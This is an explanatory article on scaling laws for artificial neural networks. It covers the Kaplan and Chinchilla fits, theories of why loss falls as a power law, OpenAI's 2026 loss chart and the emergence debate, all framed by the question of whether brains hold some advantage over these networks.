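# Scaling of artificial neural networks and the question of whether brains are superior

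## What is the argument, and what would a mysterious advantage of the brain be?

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, pass numbers to one another along adjustable connections. These networks run today's chatbots, image generators and game-playing systems. They improve smoothly as developers add data and computation, and some forecasters conclude that enough of both will bring them to human ability. Critics usually object that the brain needs far less data and energy and copes better with unfamiliar situations. The brain may simply be a large network that has been trained for a long time, or it may use methods that nobody has yet identified, in which case scaling alone may fall short.

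### How an artificial network learns

Artificial neural networks go back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell, or neuron, as a switch that is either on or off. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 added learning. Each of its connections had a weight, a number that set how much one input counted towards the output, and the machine adjusted its weights depending on whether its predictions were right. Engineers now call such adjustable numbers parameters, and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion of them. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the computational neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio calls artificial neurons "caricatures of biological neurons".

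Training needs an objective, which is the quantity the network should improve, and a loss, which measures how badly it is doing. A language model's objective is to predict the next piece of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. If it gave probability p to the symbol that came next, its loss on that symbol is −log₂ p bits. The loss is zero if p is 1, one bit if p is 1/2, and larger for smaller p. Averaging the loss over a long text gives a single score.

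To lower the score, the training program works out for each parameter w how the loss L would change if w moved slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that reduces L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. This method is called gradient descent. Backpropagation finds all the slopes at once by working backwards from the error through the layers of the network. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularized it in 1986. It did not come directly from neuroscience, and whether brains do anything similar is an open question.

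Text gives the clearest example of what falling loss means in practice. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) describes a model whose loss starts at 8 bits per character, the score for spreading probability evenly over the 256 values of a byte. Learning that "e" is more common than "z", and that a space appears every five characters or so, brings the loss to about 5 bits. Learning spelling and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. After that the gains become tiny. A model that always writes "she" for a woman called Janelle, where another picks "he" or "she" at random, saves one bit in a sentence of about seventy characters, which is less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern estimated that people score about 0.7 bits and argued that the last few tenths of a bit contain most of what anyone would call understanding, because only a model that follows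 causes, motives and arguments could predict those remaining characters.

This first and broadest stage of training is called pretraining. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, hundreds or thousands of times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel treats this as a way of using computation to produce data in the form of good examples, which the model learns to predict much as it learned to predict web pages. Reinforcement learning works only where the model already has some chance of finding a right answer.

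### Parameters and synapses

A synapse is a junction between two neurons that grows stronger or weaker with experience. Neuroscientists think most of the brain's memory is stored in synapses, so the usual comparison matches one parameter to one synapse. By that measure the brain is larger, with about 100 trillion synapses, while the Dwarkesh Podcast essay puts the leading models of mid-2026 at roughly 5 trillion parameters.

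One synapse may not be equivalent to one parameter, though. Synapses work through chemistry and precise timing, and slower chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole regions behave within seconds or minutes. Quanta Magazine reports that matching the complexity of a single biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a later essay by Gwern, says that many neuroscience results seem to imply thousands of parameters per synapse. At a thousand parameters per synapse, the brain's lead over a 5-trillion-parameter model grows from 20-fold to 20,000-fold.

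If GPT-3 had less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's capacity, it seems to do far too much for its size. Either brains are wasteful with their synapses, which conflicts with their reputation for efficiency, or the two counts measure different things. The comparison gives little more than a rough idea of storage.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the case for scaling fits in four lines:

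1. Artificial networks trained on a fixed objective improve predictably as their parameters, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent) increase.
2. Brains are physical learning systems, and they too vary in size and in length of training.
3. Known differences, such as size, training time, the kind of data and whatever evolution supplied in advance, account for the things that brains still do better.
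4. So more scale, with ordinary improvements in method, should bring artificial networks to human ability.

The claim that networks improve predictably as they scale is empirical. Researchers have measured the improvement over many orders of magnitude, but the formulas they fitted can still fail. The best measurements are of loss. Any conclusion about human ability is an inference from them, and so is any extension of the curve past the largest network anyone has trained.

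The claim that brains are physical and come in different sizes is also empirical, and hardly anyone in this debate denies it. On its own, it shows only that some arrangement of matter can produce human intelligence, not that gradient descent on text will.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the known differences between brains and artificial networks fully explain the brain's lead. Each difference can be measured, at least roughly, but whether together they would leave anything unexplained is a matter of judgement, because nobody has tested this by training an artificial network with a brain's capacity on a child's experience.

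The conclusion also depends on what "ordinary" means. If the word covers only the sort of change the field makes every year, such as cleaner data, better-tuned training or a modified architecture, the conclusion is a prediction that could turn out false. If it also covers any other improvement that proves necessary, even a new principle of learning, the conclusion could hardly be false, and we would learn little about scale from it.

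### From Moravec to Shulman

In the early 1970s the orthodox view in AI was nearly the opposite. John McCarthy's student Hans Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec, who was trying to make a computer see in stereo, thought the computers were hopelessly slow.

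Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how much computing power would match the brain. The retina performs about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. Robot-vision programs spent about 100 instructions on each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected $1,000 machines of that power in the 2020s. The method assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina does, and Moravec's own figure had risen a hundredfold since the 1970s. The record of robot vision was more persuasive evidence that hardware had limited what programs could do, since they could follow a white line at one million instructions per second and a road at a hundred million.

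Sutton (2019) generalised this to seventy years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluding that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built in human knowledge of the subject and gained for a while, then lost to search or learning that used much more computation. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game.

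Four successes chosen in hindsight do not establish a general law, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. Sutton's lesson is also narrower than some who cite it suppose. He argues against hand-built knowledge and wants researchers to supply general methods of discovery instead. The essay does not imply that the present methods are the best. A learning rule copied from the brain would fit the lesson if it kept improving with more computation.

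Gwern's 2020 essay made the stronger claim. It was prompted by GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of its predecessor but had much the same design, and which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, an ability its designers had not built in. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis holds that once engineers have an architecture that scales, sophisticated behaviour emerges from ever larger networks because it is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. Gwern suggests that this happens because a large network contains many competing partial solutions. For a few sums, a memorised table is simpler than a procedure for addition, but for all the sums on the internet the table becomes enormous, so the procedure wins. Gwern offered this as a guess on a heavily debated question.

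The essay also gives reasons for doubt. The claim that a perfect predictor of text must be intelligent had always struck Gwern as something like a magic trick, because the necessary text might not exist, or the networks might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 made Gwern more inclined to believe it. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* still calls the scaling view broadly correct, but it lists many anomalies, one of which directly damages the 2020 reasoning. Even GPT-2, a small, old model, already seems to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) better than people do, yet it was far worse than them at almost everything else. If that is right, models reached human-level loss early without gaining human-level ability.

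Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the biological half of the argument in 2023. When Patel asked him in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* for evidence that scaling would work, Shulman answered that evolution had produced intelligence by something close to brute force, and that a larger brain and a longer childhood resemble a larger model and a longer training run. He added that limits of neural networks that critics called fundamental had repeatedly disappeared with scale. He also said that brains are more efficient than present models, and took this as a sign of how much room the algorithms have to improve.

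### Superior at what?

"The brain is better" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the brain is more data-efficient, needing less experience to reach a given level of skill. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that a person encounters some 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model. It can also mean that the brain uses less energy and computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, although it is unclear whether a fair comparison should also count the hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind it. Finally, it can mean that the brain is more general, performing better on tasks unlike those it has learned from. The evidence that networks are weaker here includes their blatant errors on problems for which they had ample training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that fool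 a network but rarely a person.

A lead in one of these respects need not bring a lead in the others, and improving one can worsen another. Larger networks learn more from each example but use more operations to process it, so making a network larger could close part of the data gap while putting it further behind on energy. Language models also outdo the brain in some ways. No living person has a language model's breadth of knowledge, and models routinely memorise whole pages that a human reader would forget within minutes.

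Even if the brain has a real lead, it may have an ordinary explanation. A teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, but has already spent sixteen years moving around in the physical world, and those years account for some of the apparent gap with self-driving cars. The lead is mysterious only if some of it remains after accounting for every known difference. Patel thinks that a good deal remains. By the usual scaling formula, even unlimited parameters would cut the data a model needs only about tenfold, while people need thousands to millions of times less data than models do. He concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". His argument rules out greater size, under current methods, as the explanation for the gap, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

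Engineers may be able to match an advantage of the brain without understanding it. They built networks that generalise well without an agreed theory of why they do, and they may achieve data efficiency in the same way. Understanding may also not be enough, because if the brain's low energy use turns out to depend on its living material, a full explanation would not by itself yield a chip that uses as little. An advantage that nobody matches may still matter little to a forecast. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still held that models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result, but he expects automated AI research to make up the difference.

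An advantage of the brain, then, undermines the argument from scale only if it remains in a fair comparison and is larger than the known differences between brains and artificial networks can explain. It must also be in an ability that human-level performance requires, and networks must be unable to match it through ordinary improvements or reach the same performance another way.

The main camps diverge at different steps of the argument. TNW reported that Nando de Freitas of DeepMind thinks scaling up existing models will be enough. Hinton has gone further and suggested that GPT-4 may have a much better learning algorithm than people do. Supporters of what Gwern calls the weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind as a whole in 2020, expect that researchers must first find several right algorithms, roughly one for each job the brain does, and can then scale each of them. The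 "secret sauce" camp holds that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep networks. Steven Byrnes adopts this position for the sake of argument in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, without quite endorsing it. Some neuroscientists, including Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University, think that artificial networks cannot reason as brains do and that adding biological detail would help. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* grants that today's algorithms are very data-hungry but expects AI systems that are superhuman at AI research to invent one that needs no more data than a person. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to be superhuman at engineering within a few years but doubts that this will make them dramatically different in nature.

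## How predictably does training loss fall with more data and compute?

As a network and its training run grow, the loss falls along a power law. Every tenfold increase in data, for example, shrinks the loss (or the part of it that training can remove) by the same proportion. A power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and its exponent is the line's steepness.

### The first curves

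In 2017, Joel Hestness, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Baidu published the first broad survey, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of their data and recorded the best error at each size. In all four fields the error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponent was about 0.07 for language modelling and about 0.3 for speech recognition. At 0.3, ten times the data halves the error, but at 0.07 it removes only 15%. Better architectures lowered the error at each data size but did not increase the exponent.

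*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, reported results from transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When no other factor was limiting, the loss was inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.076, the number of tokens raised to the power 0.095, or compute raised to the power 0.050. The relationship with compute held over about seven orders of magnitude, with each tenfold increase reducing the loss by 11%. Whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference.

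Kaplan's team also noticed that their trends could not all continue indefinitely. With enough compute, the loss predicted from compute falls below the lowest loss predicted for the amount of text such a run would use. They estimated that the two predictions meet at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though the parameter and token counts could be off by perhaps a factor of ten. They guessed that at this point there might be nothing predictable left to learn from the text.

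### Dividing a budget between size and text

Training a transformer takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about four. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the number of parameters must therefore halve the number of tokens.

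Kaplan's team concluded that most of any new compute should go into making models larger. Their fit implied that ten times the compute should go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about 300 billion tokens each.

A DeepMind team overturned this two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division in three ways:

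- They gave each model size four training runs of different lengths, then noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and trained many sizes of model on each. The losses formed a valley, because a model that is too small cannot hold enough and one that is too large sees too little text.
- They fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

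By these methods, the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in Kaplan's fit. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the compute should go to training a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 155 times as large trained on 6.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's gives about 32 times for both.

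The team then tested the result on a run it had not used in the fit. The predicted best size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so the team trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and was a quarter of the size, but it did better on nearly every evaluation. By the same method, GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times the actual number.

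Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for the disagreement. The first is the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. Developers start with large steps and shrink them over the run, and the loss drops further as the steps shrink. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every model and read off losses partway through. A run stopped halfway still has large steps, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to end there. This made short training look worse than it was, which biased the fit towards large models. The second is that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the true relation curves slightly, so a line fitted to small models has the wrong slope for large ones.

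The first of these explanations did not hold up well. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its causes one at a time. They traced the gap to how Kaplan's team counted the compute used by the network's last layer, a warm-up period too long for small models, and optimiser settings that were not adjusted for model size. Correcting these gave Chinchilla's answer, and decaying the learning rate on a schedule matched to the length of training was not essential. The errors had given Kaplan's straight line the wrong slope, and as a result the largest models of two years were too big for the amount of data they were trained on.

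Chinchilla's rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Many developers train a small model for much longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

### The formula, worked through

Hoffmann's third method gives the formula that most people now mean by "the scaling law":

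L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss in nats per token, the same measure as before but with natural logarithms instead of base 2. E is the irreducible loss, the score of an ideal predictor of that text. It is above zero because even an ideal predictor can't be certain of the next word. A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite network, and it shrinks as parameters increase. B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. Kaplan's lines did not include E, and Liu points out in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that this omission biased the exponents.

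The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, N is 7×10¹⁰ and D is 1.4×10¹²:

- N^0.34 ≈ 4,868, so the size penalty is 406.4/4,868 ≈ 0.083
- D^0.28 ≈ 2,517, so the data penalty is 410.7/2,517 ≈ 0.163
- L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. At roughly four characters per token, that is 0.7 bits per character, the same as Gwern's estimate for people. Calculated the same way, Gopher's loss is 1.99, so the improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla was about 0.05.

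With ten times the compute, split equally between model size and data, a model can have 221 billion parameters and train on 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118 and the loss to 1.86, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among six and a half equally likely tokens instead of seven. This cuts the total loss by 4% and the part above E by 29%.

With the published constants, though, the formula gives a slightly lower loss when all of the extra compute goes into text, leaving the model at 70 billion parameters, than when it is split equally. That contradicts the paper's other two methods. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI traced the discrepancy to the fitting program, which had stopped before it reached the best fit. They read the data points off one of Hoffmann's charts and refitted the formula.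 The original constants matched the points poorly, and their margins of error were far too narrow. The exponent for model size had a range of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu's team calculated that such precision would take more than 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had made fewer than 500.

The new constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, extra compute is best split equally between model size and training data, as the other two methods had implied.

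| Model and text | Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the compute, divided equally | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| Ten times the compute, all on parameters | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| Ten times the compute, all on text | 1.859 | 1.931 |

The correction hardly changes the practical advice, but it does change the estimate of how much further loss can fall. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the floor by the old constants and 0.16 above it by the new ones. Halving that gap would take about 90 times the compute by the old constants and about 50 times by the new ones. The floor is the least certain number in the formula, extrapolated from runs whose losses stayed well above it.

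### Forecasts made in advance

Fitting a curve to finished training runs is much easier than predicting the result of the next one. The best-known prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible term to small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results, OpenAI used this fit to accurately predict the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. Chinchilla was a similar test with a smaller extrapolation, to about 190 times the largest compute budget in the nine-budget experiment.

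These are good results, and four orders of magnitude is a long way to extrapolate, but there are few such results. Hoffmann's team had only two comparable runs at large scale, and a company would have little reason to publish a forecast that turned out to be wrong. In both cases, the large run also used nearly the same recipe as the small ones.

According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), clear scaling laws exist only for the relation between a model's size, the amount of text it sees from a fixed mix, and its loss on text from the same mix. People also apply the word "scaling" to better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, where no relation this precise holds. The essay, by its own description mostly practitioner's intuition, also explains why the field did not find smooth scaling sooner. The data must contain an almost endless supply of rarer and subtler patterns,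 or the network learns everything there is and the loss stops falling. Signals must pass through many layers without exploding or vanishing, and the optimiser must keep making progress, which the plain methods of earlier years did not. When one of these conditions fails, a bigger model improves little or not at all, and an experimenter could easily mistake that for a limit of neural networks.

Training loss can also mislead because it depends on the choice of data. A network trained on raw web pages learns forum slang and celebrity gossip long before it learns much mathematics, because there is far more gossip. Its loss may fall as predicted while the skill its developers want barely improves. Difficult mathematics is often easier to predict, token by token, than a blog post, because a proof puts tighter constraints on what comes next. A loss figure therefore means little without knowing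 the text used. For example, a developer who adds more code to the training mix will get a lower loss on code without having improved the learning method.

Even with the recipe fixed, the line may not be quite straight. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute budgets than their power law implied, and warned that they might still be overestimating it. They also trained each model for less than one pass through the data, so D in the formula counts new tokens, and repeated tokens reduce loss less.

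### Why a power law?

Theorists have proposed explanations of the exponent based on the structure of language and others based on how transformers work. An exponent of the first kind would presumably apply to any learner, including a brain, but the second kind would not necessarily.

Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, derive how fast loss falls with network size from the dimension d of the data, which is the number of independent ways the data vary. A photograph of a face has millions of pixels, but faces vary in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting and expression. Suppose a network with N parameters covers this d-dimensional space with about N tiles and makes a simple approximation on each. The width of a tile is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The error on a tile grows as the square of its width, and the loss grows as the square of the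 error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). The theory predicts steep curves for simple data and shallow ones for rich data, and Sharma and Kaplan confirmed it on artificial tasks where they could set d themselves. It is harder to judge for language, because the implied dimension depends heavily on whose fit one uses. An exponent of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions, while Kaplan's older 0.076 implies about 53.

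In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues suppose instead that knowledge comes in separate pieces, or quanta, such as a grammatical rule or how to continue a numbered list. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. If the frequency of the k-th most useful quantum is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), then the remaining loss of a network with room for n quanta is proportional to n^(−α). The average loss curve is smooth even though the network learns each quantum suddenly. The model also assumes that a network needs a certain number of examples to learn a quantum, which implies that β = α/(1+α). With the published α of 0.34, the model predicts a β of 0.25, close to the published 0.28. With the corrected fit, it predicts 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37.

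Yizhou Liu of MIT and co-authors, in papers from 2025 and 2026 that the *Trilogy* draws together, place the cause mainly in the network. A language model has to represent many more features, meaning concepts it can recognise, than the width m of its layers, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so interference between features adds a loss proportional to 1/m. Depth helps inefficiently, because the layers mostly perform similar computations and average out one another's errors, which adds a loss proportional to 1/ℓ for ℓ layers. The third term depends on training time. The last step of a language model turns scores into probabilities, and as the predictions approach certainty, the gradients that drive learning shrink, so this term falls only as the inverse cube root of training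 time.

The Chinchilla exponents follow from these pieces. The number of parameters, N, is about 12m²ℓ. In a well-proportioned network m and ℓ grow together, so both grow as the cube root of N, and the size penalty falls as N^(−1/3). The data penalty falls as D^(−1/3). If N and D grow together, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6). Halving that loss should take 64 times the compute, which lies between the two figures from the Chinchilla constants.

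Liu fitted this version to about 200 of the data points that Besiroglu's team had recovered, and found exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, against predictions of 1, 1 and 0.33. The agreement is good, but the fit is only weak evidence that the data exponent is one third, because Besiroglu's team got 0.37 from largely the same points.

Other experiments partly support each side. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers to predict random walks on networks of linked points and found scaling laws even though the data had no power laws in them. This is evidence against any theory that requires a power law in the data. But when they trained on simpler and simpler imitations of English, the exponents shifted steadily, which should not happen if architecture alone sets them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026),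 in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to guess as more context is available. Their formula has no adjustable numbers, and it closely matched the curves of models they trained on two small collections of text.

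The theories differ on whether better architectures could make loss fall more steeply. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes that new architectures and data change only the coefficients, A and B, and not the exponents, much as Hestness's team had observed nine years earlier. Progress would then lower the line without making it steeper. Liu thinks a better architecture could make it steeper. His most optimistic case is C^(−1/2), in which four times the compute would halve the remaining loss. No one has built such a network. The brain does not learn by a transformer's rules, so on Liu's account it could well be on a steeper curve. That would give an ordinary explanation for Patel's claim that people are on a different scaling curve. If Cagnetta's team is right about text in general, a steeper curve would be harder to achieve.

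### Seven times faster

Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about how loss had changed at the leading companies. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which charts the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Log-perplexity is another name for the same average loss, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. According to the summary in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These numbers are below Chinchilla's supposed floor of 1.69 only because the test text is OpenAI's own code, which is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

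The evaluation group METR analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the scores by release date. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, compared with about one year at the new rate.

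Steady growth in compute would not produce this pattern if the training recipe stayed fixed. If a company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, then under the formula the remaining loss falls by the same fraction each year, so the yearly drop should get smaller. For the loss to fall seven times as fast from the same point, a company that had been quadrupling its compute annually would have to start multiplying it by about 16,000 each year.

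Part of the answer is that the earlier period was unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI was getting its gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. So loss did fall when OpenAI trained a bigger model during those years.

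In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) bases an ordinary explanation on this. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026. It also used compute that it had not been able to use before. gw does not insist that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out. The criticism seems fair, because such a catch-up would look just like an acceleration for a year or so and then fade. When Pachocki talks of an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, he is referring to 2027 at the earliest.

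The measurements have weaknesses too. The held-out test set is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to guess, so without a correction later models would look worse than they are, and the slow years would look slower than they were. Anthropic has since published a loss curve that also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

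OpenAI's chart does not test the scaling law, so none of this refutes it. The law relates loss to parameters, text and compute, but the chart's horizontal axis shows only dates. Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on that axis, which would separate the two explanations. If the 2026 models lie on the line through the earlier ones, the improvement came from more compute. If they lie below it, either the training method improved or the training data became more similar to the test.

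Recipes have improved in the past. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired the published training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public data of each year, and trained small models on the combinations. They had to compare the models on easy benchmark questions, since loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different data. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient in compute, and better models 3.7 times. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of what a leading model takes, and the balance may differ at full scale. But the gains are as large as those from several years of heavy spending, and the formula has no term that would have predicted them. A developer with a settled recipe can use the formula to predict roughly what loss the next run will reach. A forecast for 2030 also needs an estimate of how fast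 recipes will change, and the record on which to base one is short and uneven.

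## Does lower loss bring predictable gains in ability?

Loss is an average over tokens, while users want to know whether a model can finish a proof or repair a program. Such tasks take many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If a task needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p and cannot fix mistakes, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

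| Accuracy per step | Success on ten steps | Success on fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 85% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

When the success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%, success on the ten-step task rises more than fivefold. On the fifty-step task, it rises from nearly zero to only about 8%, and most of the possible gain comes above 95% per step.

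This would hardly show in the loss curve. A model's loss on a step is 0.32 bits if it gives the right step a probability of 80%, and 0.07 bits if it gives it 95%. If the ten decisive steps are ten tokens in a solution of a thousand, and the other tokens stay as predictable as before, the average loss falls by only 0.0025 bits per token.

Real tasks don't divide so neatly, and an AI that checks its work can recover from a mistake. But the philosopher Toby Ord has found that much the same model explains how well AI agents do on long tasks, if they have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about twenty minutes.

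### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size scored near chance and larger models did well. They called the larger models' abilities on these tasks emergent. If they were right, a developer could not use small models to predict what a large one would do, and a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from the scoring. Scores jump, as in the table's ten-step column, when only a perfect answer gets credit, but they rise steadily when each correct step gets credit.

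Changing the measure smooths some of the jumps, but later researchers found others that remained under every measure they tried, or that appeared when loss fell below a threshold. Smooth improvement on a measure that gives partial credit is also of little use to someone who needs the whole answer to be right. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that we can test the claim that error falls as a power of compute, but not the claim that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge, because the second claim doesn't specify which abilities or when.

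### Can small models forecast test scores?

The dispute left open whether anyone can extrapolate scores on a particular test. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from pretraining loss. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit that study's simple formula. On the rest, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

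They also found that the choice of text for measuring loss could change the conclusion. When they measured loss on web pages, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose how a passage continues. When they measured loss on computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On another test, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection looked better.

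The 39% does not measure the share of abilities that are predictable in principle. A yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in one set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend appeared in a set with a wider range. Another test gave erratic results in one study and regular results in a second, which offered more answer choices, among other differences. Lourie and colleagues limit their finding to current practice and expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulty.

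Changes in training data seem to cause much of the mismatch between loss and ability. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds to ability across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Developers change their data with nearly every generation of models, so people often can't rely on this relationship for the forecasts they most want, those of the next generation's abilities.

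The best direct reply to Lourie's team came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and fitted accuracy Q, adjusted for lucky guesses, to training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

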